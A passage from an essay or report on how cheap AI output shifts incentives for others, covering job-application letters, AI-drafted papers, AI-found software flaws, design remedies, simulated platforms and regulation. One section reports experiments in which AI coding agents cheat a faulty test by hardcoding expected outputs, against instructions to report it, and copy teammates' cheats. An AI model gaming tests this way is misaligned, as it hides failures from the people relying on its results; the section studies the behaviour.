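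The best available evidence concerns countries. Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* examines how states adopted new technologies over two hundred years. Most states rely on technology invented abroad, so how soon they adopt it matters more than what they can invent. States adopted technology faster when power was spread among more of them, which Milner and Solstad interpret as stronger competition. Changes in the spread of power came before changes in adoption, and governments' policies to promote technology were linked to concern about rising competition.

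This supports Dafoe, because a shift in the balance of power does not make a machine more useful to farmers or factories. But the result only concerns how fast countries adopt technologies, not why they adopt them at all when competition is weak. Lower costs at home are an obvious possible reason. The order of events also doesn't rule out a third factor, such as a war, that changed both the balance of power and the demand for technology.

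One person's behaviour can also affect another person without any competition between them. In Spence's model, applicants don't compete for a limited number of places, because the employer pays each of them what it expects them to produce. A less able applicant harms an able one only by making the signal harder to believe.

The same could happen on a course that passes every student who reaches a fixed standard, where no student gains from another's failure. If chatbots write half the essays, the examiner may require everyone to defend their essay in an interview, and the students who wrote their own will have to prepare too. A theory based on competition alone would predict no new pressure on those students.

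## Cases in which cheap AI output changed everyone's incentives

The hundred firms and the applicants' hours are invented, but researchers have measured parts of the same process in real settings. The best-studied case also involves application letters. Three others concern scientific papers, security flaws in software, and AI agents that copy one another's cheating.

### Job applications

Employers on the online marketplace Freelancer.com post one-off jobs, such as building a website, and workers reply with a price and a short letter. On 19 April 2023, the company launched a tool that writes a letter tailored to the job with one click. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had. GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, so other workers could get similar help by copying and pasting.

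Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used a language model to judge how closely each cover letter fitted the job post, and click records to measure how long the worker had spent on it. Before language models were widely used, a letter one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. This was a sizeable advantage, since bids in the sample ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort and workers who made the effort were more likely to complete the job.

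After language models spread, employers became much less willing to pay for tailoring in applicants' letters. Among letters written with the platform's tool, the more tailored ones tended to take less time to write. Tailoring also stopped predicting whether the person hired would complete the job.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studied 5.8 million bids on the same platform and measured how tailored each cover letter was by the keywords it shared with the job post. Workers who gained access to the tool sent more tailored letters, and those whose earlier letters had been least tailored improved most. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (an employer contacting the applicant) fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, although some of those may have been written with GPT-4. A worker who still spent half an hour on a letter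 therefore probably gained less from it than before.

Employers turned to workers' histories instead. The correlation between callbacks and the platform's reputation score, which is based on past reviews, rose by 22%. This hurts newcomers, who have no reviews and can no longer make up for that with a good letter. It may not help employers much either, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability.

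All these results come from observed applications and hiring. Galdin and Silbert also estimated who would lose jobs if letters stopped working as signals altogether. They fitted a model based on Spence's to the data from before language models, then simulated the same market without informative letters. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able workers tend to charge more, so they lose out when employers have to choose mainly on price. Average wages fell by 5%, and workers as a group were 4% worse off even though they no longer spent time on letters. Employers gained slightly because lower wages more than made up for weaker hires.

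The real market has changed less than the simulated one. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages in the five months after the launch, though they consider this preliminary. Letters were still of some use in that period, and employers may have hired different workers without changing the totals.

The causal evidence is fairly good. Comparing workers with and without access to the tool supports the claim that it made letters more tailored. The evidence that tailoring lost value comes from comparing the whole market before and after the launch, so GPT-4 may have contributed to the fall. That matters for attributing the fall to this particular tool, but much less for attributing it to generative AI in general. The fall also appeared within the first month and was larger among experienced employers, who were more likely to notice that letters had changed.

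### Scientific papers

Language models also made it easier to draft papers, particularly for researchers who write in a second language. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared the words in the two versions, and flagged later abstracts that resembled the rewrites. They treated researchers as having adopted language models from their first flagged paper onwards.

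Authors who adopted language models increased their output by 36% to 60% compared with similar authors who had not, depending on the repository. Across groups, the increase ranged from 23.7% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions.

More papers mean more work for reviewers, whether or not they use AI themselves. Submissions to one machine-learning conference in the study received about four reviews each. If a laboratory used to submit ten papers a year to such a conference and its output rose by 36%, other researchers would have to write about 14 more reviews a year.

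Reviewers and editors are also less able to use complex writing as a sign of quality. Among papers without signs of AI, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among the flagged papers they were less likely to be. Review scores for the conference's 7,243 submissions followed the same pattern. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on an author's reputation and university, which would undo some of the gains made by researchers outside the English-speaking world. They did not measure whether editors have done this, but it would resemble what employers did on Freelancer.com.

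The evidence about cause is much weaker here, as Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge. A researcher who finishes three papers in one spring has three chances to be flagged, and could look like someone whose output rose because of AI. The reversal could also have arisen because the measures of quality come from reviewers, who may dislike prose that sounds like a chatbot even when the research is sound. The data end in June 2024, before models arrived that can do much more of the research.

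### Software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos models so they can look for security flaws. While testing one of these models, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model in an earlier version. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that by mid-November the year's count of newly recorded flaws in all software had passed 100,000, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck says researchers found most of these flaws with the help of AI.

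Fixing flaws has not sped up nearly as much. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, the company wrote that progress used to depend on how fast people could find flaws, and now depended on how fast they could verify, disclose and patch them. Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for its own search of open-source software, as of 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
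|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, follows VulnCheck in reporting 217 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that this figure counts only the flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public register, while the higher figure of 629 includes every patch Anthropic knows maintainers have released. The backlog is large on either count. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the register gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November, while the models produced 11,813 new candidates.

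Maintainers, who are often volunteers, have to deal with the reports. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an outside check, some because maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had published, 19 were not security flaws, six were low-severity flaws, and nine still awaited a decision. If each of the 25 decided reports had taken two hours to check (an invented figure), Stenberg would have spent 50 hours to identify six low-severity flaws.

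A maintainer's incentive to read the next report is roughly:

chance that the flaw is real × value of fixing it − cost of checking

When many reports are wrong, any report whose quality the maintainer can't judge in advance is less likely to be right, including one from a careful person who found the flaw by hand. Cornelißen writes that since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, because of an "avalanche" of reports. The rule also applies to people who have never used AI to look for flaws.

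Users of the software may face more pressure too. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a patch and work out what the patch fixed. If so, a company that takes a month to install updates would run a greater risk than it used to, even though its habits haven't changed.

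AI has clearly made flaws easier to find, but it is less clear how much of the year's increase is due to AI. VulnCheck, which sells data on such flaws, says only that AI helped researchers find most of them, and researchers might have found some of those without it. Anthropic is credited with finding only 442 of the flaws published this year, about 0.5%, so Glasswing alone cannot account for the rise. The number of patches is low partly because patches take time. The well-documented burden on curl is evidence from only one project.

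Companies seem to fix flaws faster when they find them in their own code. Anthropic reported in May that business customers had used one of its tools to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The two figures cover different kinds of flaw, but Anthropic's explanation is plausible. A company that finds a flaw in its own product benefits from fixing it. When an outsider reports a flaw to a volunteer, the outsider gets the credit and the volunteer has to fix it.

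### AI agents that copy a cheat

AI agents can also affect one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly copies of one OpenAI model. The agents worked on programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. Their instructions were not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. An agent could cheat by making its program return the answer the faulty test expected.

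When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a file containing their teammates' earlier code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours, without labels. On one problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

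The shared file might have taught the agents how to pass the test, or suggested that cheating was allowed. Vaid separated these effects by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. When the file added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Permission therefore mattered, but most agents copied the method even without it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

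The experiments changed one thing at a time, so they establish cause better than any of the studies of people. The comparison between neighbours is weaker evidence, because agents with cheating neighbours could differ in other ways, such as whether honest agents nearby had posted warnings. Cheating also did not always spread. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. One of the models Vaid tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated in any experiment, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

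How far this applies outside the laboratory is uncertain. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a real case in which OpenAI's agents shared exploits on a message board. The agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may only have encouraged something they were doing anyway.

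### What affordances predicted, and what took economics

| Case | What became easier | Who else it affected | Evidence that AI was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job applications | Writing a tailored letter | Workers who write their own letters, and newcomers | Fairly good |
| Scientific papers | Drafting a polished paper | Reviewers and editors | Weak |
| Software flaws | Finding a flaw | Maintainers, and people who report flaws found by hand | Good for single projects, weaker for the total |
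| AI agents | Passing a faulty test | Agents who saw the cheat | Strong in the laboratory |

The affordance account is best at predicting who would change their behaviour most. A writing tool saves more effort for people who find writing difficult, and the largest gains went to workers whose letters had been least tailored and to researchers in countries where English is a second language. In the software case, a queue was predictable from what the models could do well, because they made flaws much easier to find but did not make it equally easy for volunteers to check and patch them.

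Affordances explain much less about what happens to everyone else. The features of a letter-writing tool don't imply that employers will turn to reputation scores, or that able workers will lose jobs because they charge more. Galdin and Silbert needed a model of what employers believe and what workers' time costs to predict those results. Mozilla and curl's maintainer both received help in finding flaws, but a description of the tool doesn't show who will pay for the repairs. For scientific papers, the economic half of the explanation is still mostly a forecast, because nobody has measured how editors have responded.

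The experiments with agents can be explained with hardly any economics. A teammate's cheat revealed a hidden affordance, and the "accepted" label made using it seem legitimate; legitimacy is one of Davis and Chouinard's conditions. But the benefit of cheating did not depend on how many others cheated, and an honest agent lost nothing when its neighbours passed the test. The cheating spread by imitation, without a change in incentives as economists would define them. The case is also a poor fit for Shah and colleagues' definition of structural risk, because a better-behaved model would have prevented the harm.

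None of the four cases is a catastrophe. Even in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, where letters convey nothing, the total benefit to workers and employers falls by only 1%. VulnCheck knows of attacks using just two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, and the cheating agents were solving exercises. The people affected also had time to adapt. Employers who stop trusting letters can look at reviews instead, and a bad choice leaves them with one poor website. Adapting would be much harder for a government that stops trusting its nuclear deterrent in a crisis, because it may have only hours to find a substitute.

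## Redesigning affordances as a remedy

If one design changed what everybody gains from posting attacks or sending polished letters, another might change it back. Facebook tried this when it cut the weight of an angry reaction to zero. But most evidence on such remedies covers only people who use the redesigned product. Removing a cause may also leave some of its effects in place, as with X's feed.

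### Friction, defaults and hidden numbers

Friction is a deliberate obstacle, such as a message asking people to reconsider before they share a post. *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) tested three such messages on people who had chosen to share disinformation. Between 66% and 78% still wanted to share it afterwards, depending on the message. Since everyone had initially chosen to share, the rate could only fall, and some people might have changed their minds if the researchers had just asked again without a message. Nudges had even less effect in the field experiment *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025), where followers of misinformation did not change whom they followed.

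Changing a default can do more, and can affect people who never see the setting. In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Until then, apps could track anyone who hadn't found the setting to stop it. Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022. Advertising on Facebook became less valuable, even to advertisers who had never changed a setting on an iPhone. Apple could impose the requirement on every app at once because it controlled the phones.

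Platforms can also hide the numbers that reward people for popular posts. Instagram tested hiding like counts and in 2021 let users choose whether to hide them, after some people said the change was helpful and others said it was annoying. An optional setting is a weak remedy because people who hide the counts still compete for attention with people who post to get likes.

### Tools that hold back text

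A designer can also make an AI tool refuse part of the work. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, had 398 people write an essay about the four-day working week under one of four conditions:

- no AI;
- a chatbot that would write text from the start;
- a chatbot that at first only guided them, and would write text once their draft contained a position and an argument for it;
- the same restricted chatbot, but with a timer that lifted the restriction whatever they had written.

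Text copied from the chatbot made up 47% of the average essay in the second group and 27% in the third. The third group took longer to write but spent less time later checking passages for errors, so the total time did not differ significantly. In the timer group the share of copied text was 25%, which suggests that having to argue first was not what reduced copying. Arguing first may have had other benefits, since the third group asked the chatbot more questions than the timer group and checked the passages faster. This comparison is rough because Su and colleagues recruited the timer group later, and more than a third of its members finished without getting access to text generation.

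Many actors prepare for a role by writing diary entries as their character. Actor's Note, a journaling program for actors, reads the script and offers three questions a day, such as what the character most regrets, but leaves the writing to the actor. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Actor's Note*, studied 29 actors for 14 days. Each actor wrote with the questions for six days and without them for eight. In the first six-day comparison, the questions lowered the reported burden of writing by about 1.3 points on a seven-point scale and raised confidence by about 1 point. Over the whole study, actors started writing after an average of 142 seconds with the questions and 228 seconds without them. The questions did not measurably change the actors' understanding of the character.

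Kang (2026), in *Stop Writing for Me*, calls this design "generative refusal" and argues that it makes people do the thinking a text generator would do for them. The study cannot test that claim, because it compared the questions with a blank page rather than with an AI that writes. The results suggest that questions make it easier to begin. But the actors wrote no more often with the questions than with a blank page, averaging 26.5 entries a day in both conditions (159 in six days and 212 in eight).

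People also react differently to obstacles. In *Drag or Traction* (2026), some designers who worked with deliberately unfinished AI output called the friction "liberating", while others found it only a drag. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) recommends explaining the reason for a pause, because poorly targeted friction causes frustration instead of reflection.

The actors wanted to write their own journals, but a job applicant who wants a finished letter will look for a tool without obstacles. Even if every tool had obstacles, they might be too small to restore an old signal. In the earlier example, a letter was a reliable sign of ability only while a less able applicant needed more than two hours to write one, so ten minutes of compulsory thinking would not make it reliable again.

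### A simulated platform

Researchers can't redesign a platform for one society and keep an identical society for comparison, so some of them simulate one. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a simple imitation of Twitter with 500 users, each played by a language model:

1. Each user had a description based on a respondent to the American National Election Studies, a survey of voters. It covered age, income, religion, party and interests, and a language model added a job and hobbies.
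2. At each step, the program picked a user at random and showed them ten posts, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from strangers.
3. The model decided, in character, whether to repost something, write about a news headline or follow someone.
4. The program repeated this for 10,000 steps, and Larooij and Törnberg ran the whole simulation five times.

Three familiar harms appeared. Users sorted themselves by party, which the E-I index measures:

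(ties between parties − ties within parties) / all ties

The average was −0.84, so only about 8% of ties crossed party lines. Attention was also very unequal, with a tenth of users holding 75% to 80% of all followers. Finally, strongly partisan users attracted more followers and reposts, although the correlations were weak (0.11 and 0.09).

Half of each feed consisted of strangers' posts chosen for their popularity. That is a simple ranking by engagement, so Larooij and Törnberg are not quite right to say that these harms arose without a recommendation algorithm. The first of their six interventions tests that claim better because it replaced the popular posts with the newest ones. Party sorting and the advantage of partisans survived, but attention became much less concentrated. The table gives that concentration as a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same number of followers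 and close to 1 if one person has them all.

| Intervention | What improved | What did not improve, or got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Show strangers' newest posts | Gini for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51 | Sorting remained, and partisans' advantage grew |
| Favour posts with few reposts | The largest following fell from 203 to 132 | Sorting and partisans' advantage remained |
| Favour posts from the other party | Very little | Users still engaged mostly with their own side |
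| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | Ties across parties rose to about 13%, and partisans' advantage shrank | Attention became slightly more concentrated |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Very little | Users followed and reposted slightly more, with the same partisan preferences |
| Hide biographies | Very little | Attention became slightly more concentrated |

Larooij and Törnberg made these changes more extreme than a company would accept, to estimate the most that such changes could achieve. They attribute the modest results to a feedback loop between reposting and following. A repost introduces the original post's author to new readers, some of whom follow that author, so a partisan's choice of what to repost also shapes what other people see later.

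### Can language models stand in for users?

Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, found that when the simulated users had full descriptions, hardly any of them followed members of the other party, and every Democrat described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean. Removing the lines about whom a user loved or hated, which party they supported and how they had voted brought the share of cross-party ties close to the 21.5% that another study had found among American legislators on Twitter. No version matched all the real-world figures.

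Much of the sorting in the 2025 simulation may therefore come from a few sentences in the descriptions. Removing the same lines from users' public biographies had little effect, which may also explain why hiding biographies had done so little.

Other work points in the same direction:

- Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, changed only the layout of a description. This shifted cooperation in a simple game by up to 76 percentage points in one model and by 1 point in another.
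- *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?* (2026) reports that people in networks generated by language models stick to their own kind more than people in real networks do.
- *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) reproduced the direction of a real experiment on getting people to vote, but its effects were about ten times too large.

Ye and colleagues want the strictest checks for claims about interventions, because readers may mistake a simulated effect for a prediction.

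A November 2026 study uses simulated users more cautiously, to choose which ideas to test on people. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, showed 13,835 AI agents feeds of 40 real posts and measured how much of their activity involved news:

| Feed | Share of activity involving news |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 7.6% |
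| Four news posts added | 12.0% |
| Two added under a celebrity's name | 15.0% |
| Two added and moved to the top | 40.8% |

People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but a language model may do so for different reasons, because it reads the whole feed as one long text. Li and colleagues could check only the effect of adding posts against human behaviour. For each extra percentage point of news in the feed, the agents' news share rose by 1.1 to 1.3 points, compared with about 1.4 in an experiment on YouTube. The agents' actions also did not affect one another's feeds, so even an accurate result would not close the aggregation gap.

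Simulations with simple rules avoid the problem of caricatured descriptions, though they depend on their own assumptions. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues, 2026) compares newest-first feeds with feeds ranked by popularity on four kinds of simulated platform. On one organised like Reddit, the ranking made no detectable difference. On one where any post can reach anybody, like TikTok, ranking by popularity cut the share of posts that anyone saw from 16.9% to 0.2%, and early posts had the advantage regardless of quality. If this holds for real platforms, a law about ranking could have a large effect on one platform and none on another. However, the Reddit result may be specific to the model, because fewer than 1% of posts there were seen under either ranking.

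### When more checking tells evaluators less

Employers and universities can also respond to AI, for example by adding a supervised test to a written application. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, shows that they can learn less about applicants after adding such a test, because the company that sells the AI tool responds to the change.

The model builds on Spence's. Applicants are either able or less able, and each gains 1 from being judged able rather than less able. They can submit a letter and do a supervised work trial. AI helps only with the letter, and the employer can't see who used it. A single AI company decides how much to improve its tool for each group and what to charge.

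In Vaccari's example, 95% of applicants are able. Without a trial, they prove their ability with letters so elaborate that the other 5% don't find them worth matching, so the employer can tell the two groups apart. The able applicants buy a lot of AI help, so the company profits from improving its tool for them.

Now suppose a regulator requires employers to offer a trial that takes a less able applicant up to 0.9 in effort. Able applicants can prove most of their ability in the trial and would buy much less help with letters, so the company no longer profits from improving the tool for them. It earns more by helping less able applicants match everyone else's letter. Passing for an average applicant is worth 0.95 to them, so they can complete the whole trial and still have 0.05 left for the letter. Everyone then submits the same evidence, so the employer can't use it to tell applicants apart.

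A longer trial would solve the problem. Once it could cost the less able applicants 1 or more, able applicants could prove themselves through the trial alone. The danger in this example therefore comes from checking that is substantial but not quite enough. Vaccari proves that such cases can exist but does not show that they are common. The extra checking also has to come from outside, because an employer who foresaw the result would not pay for it.

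### Why one company seldom goes first

AI companies could add friction themselves, but each has a reason to wait for the others. Suppose two companies each sell an essay-writing tool to 100,000 students for €10 a month. One starts requiring students to enter an argument before its tool writes anything, and 20,000 of them switch to the other company. The first company loses €200,000 a month, and the essays of the students who switched are no more their own work than before. If both companies added the requirement and 2,500 students cancelled at each, each would lose only €25,000 a month.

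Real companies have similar worries. Larooij and Törnberg note that chronological feeds often reduce engagement. Less flattering chatbots might do the same. A company can still sell products with added friction to people who want them. The actors rated the usability of Actor's Note at 83 out of 100, which is usually considered excellent. But people who want to avoid the work will choose another product.

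The psychologist Nick Chater and the economist George Loewenstein think voluntary fixes can even get in the way of better ones. *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022) distinguishes policies that help individuals cope within a system (the "i-frame") from policies that change its rules, such as taxes and bans (the "s-frame"). Behavioural scientists, including Chater and Loewenstein, had concentrated on i-frame policies, with disappointing results. The two argue that this focus on individuals drew attention and support away from s-frame policies, and that companies encouraged it to avoid regulation. The oil company BP, for example, popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint.

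Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found that people were less likely to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a nudge towards green energy. Telling them how little the nudge would achieve reduced this effect.

Sunstein and other defenders of nudging reply that governments can use both kinds of policy, and often do. A choice in a survey is also weak evidence about what a parliament will do. The two frames can also overlap, as in British law, which requires employers to enrol most workers in a pension but leaves the workers free to opt out. These objections weaken the claim that individual fixes always compete with systemic ones. But the essay-writing company still needs a rule that binds its rival, which fits Shah and colleagues' view that structural risks often call for new norms or institutions.

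### Laws that act on design

Article 25 of the European Union's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to choose freely. Its examples include making a service harder to cancel than to join. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that users took to mean a verified identity. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll and autoplay broke other parts of the Act.

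Article 25 protects the people who use an interface. A tool that writes job applications could comply and still reduce the value of letters written by people who never use it.

In the United States, plaintiffs are asking courts to treat harmful design as a defect or a deception. In 2023, a federal judge ruled that families suing social media companies could pursue claims about poor parental controls and accounts that are hard to delete. The judge barred claims about endless feeds because federal law protects platforms when they publish other people's content. In a separate case in March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms, a verdict both companies disputed.

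OpenAI now faces similar suits over ChatGPT. Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October, after Florida did so in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although it encouraged delusions and in some cases assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says its protections for young users lead the industry.

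Such suits can make a dangerous design more expensive for the company that chose it. They work best when a court can trace an identifiable person's injury to one product. A skilled freelancer who loses work because clients no longer trust anyone's letters would struggle to name a defendant.

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which turn pictures of clothed people into fake nudes, protects people who never use the product. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the ban had taken effect in December. It also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. In Davis and Chouinard's terms, the law requires products to "refuse" this use, so a company that complies won't lose customers to a rival that can lawfully offer it. People who run an open-weight image model on their own computers may still be able to make such pictures, but selling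 an easy way to do so in the EU is now illegal.
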